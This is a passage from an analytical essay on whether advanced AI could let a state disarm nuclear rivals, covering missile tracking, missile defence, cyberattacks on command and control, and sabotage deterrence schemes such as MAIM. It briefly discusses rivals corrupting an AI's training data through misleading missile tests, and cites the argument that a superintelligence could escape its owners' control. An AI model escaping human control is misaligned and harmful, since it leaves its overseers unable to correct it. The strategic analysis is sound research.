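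The harder part is knowing which vehicle is a missile launcher. AI is well suited to this task, but it can be confidently wrong. The US Air Force tested an experimental program that had learned to spot a missile from an oblique angle. When the test switched to several missiles seen from almost overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. That was in 2021, and current models are far better at recognising images. The more lasting problem is that the defender chooses what the AI can learn from. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not use all its tricks in peacetime exercises, so nobody can be sure that a program will recognise them in a war.

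Some of these tricks are cheap. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the best satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. Missile crews could also use land lines instead of radios, or broadcast hundreds of fake signals for every real one. AI may be able to predict where crews will go from their past habits, but crews can choose their routes at random.

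Studies of radar tracking mostly find that the defender has the advantage. MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or existing countermeasures would probably keep space radar from seriously threatening mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, a Chinese analysis, Li (2007) doubted that the proposed American radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. Neither study covers an attacker with AI far beyond the defender's. Even so, any AI would have very little to distinguish a missile truck from other trucks that look exactly like it, unless it could also read messages or recruit spies.

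### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its whole territory from long-range missiles. According to Air University's *COTS and Space-Based Missile Defense*, an older US Air Force article, each has a 58 per cent chance of hitting its target, so the system fires four at each missile to raise the chance to 97 per cent. The interceptors are therefore enough for only 11 missiles, and the programme had cost about $70 billion.

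Aschenbrenner proposes having robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The table shows how many interceptors it would take to stop 600 warheads if each interceptor had a 58 per cent chance of stopping its target and failures were independent.

| Interceptors fired at each warhead | Total needed | Average number of warheads that land | Chance that any lands |
|---|---|---|---|
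| 1 | 600 | 252 | Almost certain |
| 4 | 2,400 | 19 | Almost certain |
| 8 | 4,800 | 0.6 | 44% |
| 13 | 7,800 | Less than 0.01 | Less than 1% |

An economy that could make millions of interceptors could easily make enough by this arithmetic, which leaves out decoys. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence couldn't tell apart from it, the case in the bottom row would require about 86,000 interceptors. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. And if one decoy could fool every interceptor, the interceptors wouldn't fail independently.

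AI could help tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy warned that rivals would have a strong incentive to corrupt the AI's training data, for example by making their decoys behave misleadingly in missile tests they knew the Americans were watching.

It is better to hit missiles before they release any decoys, while their engines are still burning. That phase lasts three to five minutes, and for Chinese missiles in silos it happens deep inside China. Fetter and Sankaran knew of no workable way to intercept missiles during this phase from the ground. President Trump's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, is meant to use interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so most are in the wrong place at any given time. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that the system would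 need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. These would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars at first, and more later to replace satellites that fell out of orbit. The number needed depends heavily on how long the missile burns, so China could make the system much more expensive by building missiles that burn faster. According to Stein and colleagues, Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

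AI could make the interceptors cheaper, but it couldn't keep them stationary above China. Thousands of them would also be hard to hide, and the rival could prepare while they were being built. China and Russia are already developing gliding warheads that fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, too low for the current American interceptors that work in space. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, bypassing missile defences.

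*WMD* (2025), published by the US National Defense University Press, warned that merely trying to build Golden Dome could put the Chinese and Russian deterrents at risk "at least for a time".

### Hacking command and control

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control and the hardest to judge. AI has also improved especially quickly at software. Pruet and colleagues cite cybersecurity as an example of how AI can become extraordinarily capable in one area before others. An attack on software doesn't need new factories, and the defender might not know about it until it was used.

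The attacker would have to do more than break into one network. Lalwani said the American system alone has over 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. States use different frequencies and software for different links, and some equipment may not be digital. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviets built to ensure retaliation if their leaders were killed.

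A partial success could still matter a great deal, because the American president can order missiles out of their silos during an attack only if both satellites and radars have detected it. Fetter and Sankaran calculated that the order must come at least nine minutes before the warheads land, and that the president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary missile attack. A hypersonic glider, which radar detects later, would leave about two minutes. If hackers blinded the satellites, as Amodei fears, the rule would forbid the launch even if the radars worked, though submarines could still retaliate. A president could change the rule, but probably not in the time available.

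China may be more exposed to this kind of attack in peacetime because it stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. Crews would need orders to bring them together, and an attacker who delayed those orders by a few hours would have more time to find the launchers.

The attacker would struggle to know whether the malware worked. Winter-Levy pointed out that testing it on the real network might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to build a copy of the network, which would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The malware would also have to stay inside the real network for a long time, and the defender might find it. The defender could use AI to look for flaws too, even if its model were slightly worse. The simplest protection is to keep some links so basic that there is little to hack, and older technology can do this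 as well as newer technology.

### Sabotage by small drones

Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones have the least evidence behind them. They would have to cross or hide in a huge country, find its weapons, avoid discovery and act together, perhaps after waiting for months.

The closest real example is Ukraine's attack in June 2025. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia on lorries, launched them near air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and damaged or destroyed a significant number of bombers. The attack shows that cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear force that had seemed safe behind its borders. But the bombers were parked in the open at known bases, and Russia's silos and submarines were untouched. A silo has a heavy lid to protect the missile from a nearby nuclear explosion, so a tiny drone could do little to it from outside. A drone would also have to find the right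 tunnel before it could damage a launcher inside.

AI could make drones better at recognising targets and at working without a radio link, which defenders can jam. The energy problem would be harder to solve, because a small machine can carry only a small battery and a small explosive charge. Denser batteries may well come, and Pruet and colleagues list them among the advances that could change the military balance. Small drones would probably be most useful as hidden sensors that report when a launcher leaves its base. But they would have to transmit those reports, and transmissions can give them away. Tags on submarines have the same problem. Stefanick reasoned that a tag would need a signal powerful enough for the attacker to hear, which the defender could hear too.

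Defenders can respond with guards, nets, jammers, sealed entrances and frequent inspections. These measures are familiar, but they take time and money, and a government might not see the need until after the first attack.

### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

A better way of finding missile trucks would let an attacker disarm its opponent only if the attacker could also deal with submarines, silos and any weapons that get launched, all within the same few minutes or hours. Otherwise the opponent would retaliate with whatever survived. Suppose an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of completely destroying each of China's three main nuclear forces (silos, trucks and submarines). If the three results were independent, the attacker would have only an 86 per cent chance of destroying them all. To have a 99 per cent chance overall, it would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent against each.

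The methods can partly make up for each other's failures, but an attacker is least likely to have delayed the missiles it never found. Partial success is much easier, and some American planners value it. Winter-Levy noted that the US government has long tried to limit the damage from a nuclear war by threatening its rivals' weapons, and that in this view losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

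The attacker must also be confident that its plan will work before it strikes, but it can't test the whole plan. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk the country on it. The Air Force's targeting program also reported high confidence in its results.

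This argument is strong, but it may weaken as AI improves. An attacker can test parts of the plan in advance. It can predict where launchers will go next week and check the predictions against other sources, or quietly trail submarines for a year. A president who had seen an AI be right hundreds of times in such tests might trust it about the attack itself. But no record of success can show whether the rival has a submarine or a hidden tunnel that the AI has never noticed. The rival could also behave differently in a real crisis.

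### Could a defender a year or two behind protect itself?

Most of the defences described so far don't need advanced AI, and neither do putting nets over roads, as Lalwani suggested, or driving launchers faster, as in Winter-Levy's example. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI may help with military deception as much as with detection, and that some of the attacker's problems may be too hard to compute even for very advanced AI. Winter-Levy wasn't sure he would go that far. The defender also has an easier task, because it has to save only a few weapons, while the attacker has to find them all.

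A defender with last year's AI could probably still hide trucks and run decoys, but it might not do so in time. Winter-Levy said the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states adapt. Aschenbrenner estimates that two years of automated research would equal twenty years of ordinary progress. Stefanick expects submarines to stay safe for at least twenty years, but he assumes that both sides' technology improves in parallel. His forecast therefore doesn't cover a case in which one side makes twenty years' worth of progress before the other.

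A defender that sees a rival launch thousands of interceptors or scatter sensors across an ocean can start building decoys in response. It would see nothing if the rival used a program to find launchers in satellite images the rival already had. Winter-Levy thought such a hidden advance could open a larger window of vulnerability. He cited research by Austin Long and Brendan Green that found the Soviets were slow to adapt to American submarine tracking between the 1960s and the 1980s. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

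The attacker would also be slow. It would have to test new systems, train people to use them and rewrite its war plans. Winter-Levy doubted that governments could do this as fast as AI could invent things. Automated armies might shorten the delay, but a president would still have to be persuaded.

A lead of several months, which Anthropic thought the United States had in May 2026, would leave little time to build anything large. The main danger would be a breakthrough in hacking or in analyzing existing data. A lead of two years or more, combined with the research speeds and robot factories that Aschenbrenner predicts, would be much more dangerous. Nobody has good evidence that submarines and mobile missiles would stay safe against such a lead. China would be easier to disarm than Russia or the United States, but it could reduce this vulnerability with existing technology by loading more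 warheads onto its missiles and keeping more submarines at sea.

After a workshop, CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that Russia and China both appear to believe they are still vulnerable to an American nuclear first strike, despite more than a decade of modernising their forces (CGSR, 2026).

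## Would the claim give rivals reason to act first?

The claim gives rivals reason to act first if they believe it. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent in two years also expects to be easier to threaten then, so it has most reason to act soon. At this stage it hardly matters whether the claim is true. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

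Suppose China's leaders became convinced that American AI would soon be able to find all their submarines and missile trucks. They would have roughly four options:

- build more warheads, load more of them onto missiles and keep more submarines at sea
- prepare to launch as soon as sensors report an attack
- secretly sabotage American AI projects, for example by hacking
- openly attack data centres or chip factories.

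Building more warheads is the safest response for everyone, but it is slow. At the recent rate, two years would add only about 200. Launch on warning is quicker to adopt, but it leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the report was false. Launch on warning would also make a state that fears AI rely on warning systems that Amodei thinks AI might hack. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states losing ground may be tempted to automate launch decisions.

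More warheads and faster launches help only if some arsenal could survive the other side's AI. A government that thinks none could has to stop its rival from finishing the AI. A modest version of the disarming claim therefore encourages rearmament, while the strongest versions, such as Aschenbrenner's, in which superintelligence might deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely, encourage attack.

*Situational Awareness* warns that, at least initially, the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous". A footnote explains that there will be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters", meaning the data centres that run the AI, before their owner gains something like impenetrable missile defence and leaves everyone else permanently behind. The warning applies to everyone, including America, and the essay doesn't recommend such an attack. It also raises concerns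 about Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips, and compares the situation to Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been there.

### How likely is an attack?

States have bombed rivals' weapons programmes before. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of those countries could answer with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969. In both cases the stronger side held back, although retaliation would have been far weaker than it would be today.

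Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of AI would start a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country fighting a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again, especially if its rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. The first reason looks weaker now that Washington and Beijing have a hotline for AI incidents.

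In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of a preventive war is low overall. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Under the entente strategy, the coalition would hold the monopoly, so the greater risk may come from the coalition, which might be tempted to attack China just before China caught up.

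In the newsletter issue *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, uses RAND research to illustrate an awkward choice. RAND found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring a decisive military advantage. Telling governments how powerful AI may become could therefore make war more likely, but not telling them is hardly better.

Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that estimates of the danger "vary dramatically", with the RAND researchers at the low end. The low estimate seems more plausible for an open attack on data centres, since the attacker would be risking its cities to avoid a loss that may never come. It is less reliable for covert hacking, which states already do to each other in peacetime.

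### The Manhattan Trap

Gideon Futerman, who had accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the danger he described, developed the argument with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that they think any case for racing needs. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires it to undermine nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They don't defend either assumption. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

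1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. They might hope to keep the war limited by using hacking or conventional weapons.
2. An AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if its owners lost control of it. The very rapid progress needed for such an advantage would also make control harder.
3. The few people in charge of the AI would gain the same overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

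Katzke and Futerman accept that a state could race without a serious risk of war if one of three conditions held. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then, as Futerman had argued earlier, there would be less reason to race. The state might keep its progress secret, which they think is unlikely. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but that requires a close race, which would leave no time for safety.

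The trap argument applies clearly to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions openly. It applies less clearly to Amodei. Katzke and Futerman cite his phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as reasons for China to be afraid, but the plan he set out in 2024 would make sense even if China's nuclear deterrent still worked. A coalition that wanted only better drones and a richer economy would give its rivals far less reason to attack. But it would have to convince them that it wanted nothing more, and Amodei's later doubts about nuclear deterrence make that harder.

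They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The numbers below are theirs, and show what one state gains in each case. (They print the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which must be a slip, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other side did.)

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
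| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better once *p* passes 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even very imperfect inspections could work.

The result depends heavily, however, on the 0 for holding back while the rival races. If AI can cancel nuclear deterrence, that outcome puts a state at its rival's mercy. If we score it as −50, a state has to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. So the disarming claim makes both sides want an agreement more, but also makes each need much better proof that the other is keeping it. The 2 for racing alone is also disputable. It is low because Katzke and Futerman expect a lone racer to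 suffer war, loss of control or tyranny. Someone who thought those risks small might score winning alone above 10, and would then race however much they trusted the other side.

### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the same fear but proposes to use it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. It might make the oceans transparent enough to expose submarines, locate mobile launchers, and build missile defences good enough to stop any remaining missiles. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", or overwhelming superiority in non-nuclear weapons. They describe these as possibilities, so their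 claim that a state could disarm its rivals is conditional.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage it, not tolerate it as its supporters assume. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If either country made a bid for sole control, the other would disable its AI. Sabotage would begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and eventually to strikes on other targets. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

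Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable, when neither side could safely strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are unhelpful because the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and the proposal only tries to make it more predictable. They are probably right about the urge, at least among governments that believe the disarming claim, but it is less clear that the proposal would make it more predictable.

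In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is harder to detect. American officials professed surprise when DeepSeek released R1. Progress may also come in bursts and happen in many laboratories at once. The spying needed to follow it would help each side steal the other's work. Mistakes would be dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage it needlessly, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Arnold fears that each side would then want to attack first because it expected the other to.

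Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI would probably need months or years of automated research to reach superintelligence, which leaves other states time to notice. They also think both countries could agree on inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The reasoning is only partly circular, since ordinary spying and satellite images would supply some information, but a state would still be making its most dangerous decisions with less evidence than inspections would provide.

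Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks's example of a red line for AI is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that companies approach that point gradually and that general progress brings it closer even when nobody is aiming for it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be.

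That reply works better for power grids than for AI, because everyone agrees that blacking out a country is an attack, while companies do research every day. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and no government has publicly attacked an American laboratory over it. China may not have noticed, may not care, or may be acting in secret. In each case, the line is not yet working as a public deterrent.

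A threat to sabotage a rival's AI programme may not be believed. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also only cause delays, because developers can go back to an earlier saved copy of a damaged model. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) notes that a country which gives in to the threat loses its AI programme anyway, so it may as well carry on and risk the sabotage.

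Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival has to spend money protecting itself, and doing so while refusing to talk reveals its intentions. This is a fair point, but sensible companies also protect their laboratories against thieves. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want much better security at American laboratories. Under MAIM, China could interpret guards and buried cables there as preparation for a bid for dominance.

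The scheme also depends on what rivals expect. IAPS observes that the size of the gap in AI capabilities matters more than who crosses a threshold first. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, Beijing is unlikely to expect the United States to disempower it, so it has little reason to risk a war. MAIM is therefore most relevant if the entente strategy opens a large lead.

Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each protect its own so well that an attack would achieve little. He relies on the view that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so a rival will never face one moment when it has to act or lose everything. If he is wrong, the promises would become harder to keep just when they mattered most.

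### What advocates of racing can reply

A coalition with a large and well-hidden lead might get through the dangerous period quickly, which would lower the total risk of an attack. If the chance of an attack were 5 per cent a year, cutting the race from four years to one would reduce the total risk from about 19 per cent to 5 per cent. In a set of papers published by RAND, Sarah Kreps made the related argument that faster progress towards AGI could improve stability.

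The risk that a rival acts first probably varies from year to year. It should be highest when the rival realises that it is losing, and a large lead makes that easier to recognise. Hiding the lead would be difficult, since large data centres are easy to spot and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman add that poor security lets the rival keep up by stealing the research, while very good security gives it more reason to use force. A secret lead also doesn't help in bargaining, because the leader has to reveal it before anyone will make concessions.

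Aschenbrenner would rather rely on his deal with China, partly to avoid what he calls "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. The weakness is that China would get the offer only once it was clearly losing, when it would have the strongest reason to attack. An earlier offer would be safer, but China would then have less reason to accept poor terms.

A rival would also have to believe the assurances it was given. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, and find two problems. A penalty that would deter a government from breaking its word today may look trivial once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. And a sincere promise binds only as long as its makers stay in office and don't change their minds. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that American assurances would not reassure Russia.

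Patell and Guest think the problem is easier when rivals are uncertain, which they almost certainly would be. China might doubt that AI can disarm it, that America will get such an AI, and that America would use it to threaten China's survival. If Beijing gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. A partly believable promise that cut the last to 10 per cent would reduce the overall chance to one in forty, which may be low enough to make war look unwise. The promise also doesn't have to last for ever if China expects to catch up. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. I think this is the best of the replies, but the coalition would have to mean its promise, and Amodei's hope of weakening autocracies from within conflicts with that.

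The other reply is that China would race whatever America did, so holding back would only mean losing. Katzke and Futerman accept the logic. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A state that cares only about survival would then race. The argument depends on the second number, which advocates of racing mostly assume is high. Aschenbrenner writes that Americans should expect "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" once Beijing understands what is at stake.

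This reply also doesn't address the risk of attack. A China that was racing hard and falling behind would be more dangerous than one that wasn't racing at all, because it would already believe that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage.

### How China reads these proposals

So far there is little sign that China's leaders share Aschenbrenner's view. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with spreading AI through the economy mattering as much as having the best model, and don't see a moment of "profound strategic disadvantage" approaching. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both are Western readings of Chinese opinion, which could change quickly.

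China's commerce ministry responded within days to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September call to slow down AI, describing it as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times asked three Chinese researchers to comment. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, called the proposal hostile and complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once AI is expected to settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

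These comments concern trade and technology. They are good evidence that Beijing distrusts the offer of cooperation, but not of what its nuclear planners think. Stan noted that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Patell and Guest cite similar behaviour in the armed forces. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. These researchers may read Amodei's remarks about submarines and satellites in the same way, though nobody has shown that they do.

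According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which a weaker nuclear power is safe as long as both sides remain vulnerable. An AI that made one side invulnerable would violate this principle. Katzke and Futerman draw this connection themselves, citing two American studies of Chinese thinking about deterrence but no Chinese text on AI and nuclear weapons. China also officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although they note that its recent build-up has made some observers doubt that promise.

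China's nuclear build-up began too early to show that China already fears AI. Researchers found its new missile silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, three years before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons had worried Chinese strategists for decades before that.
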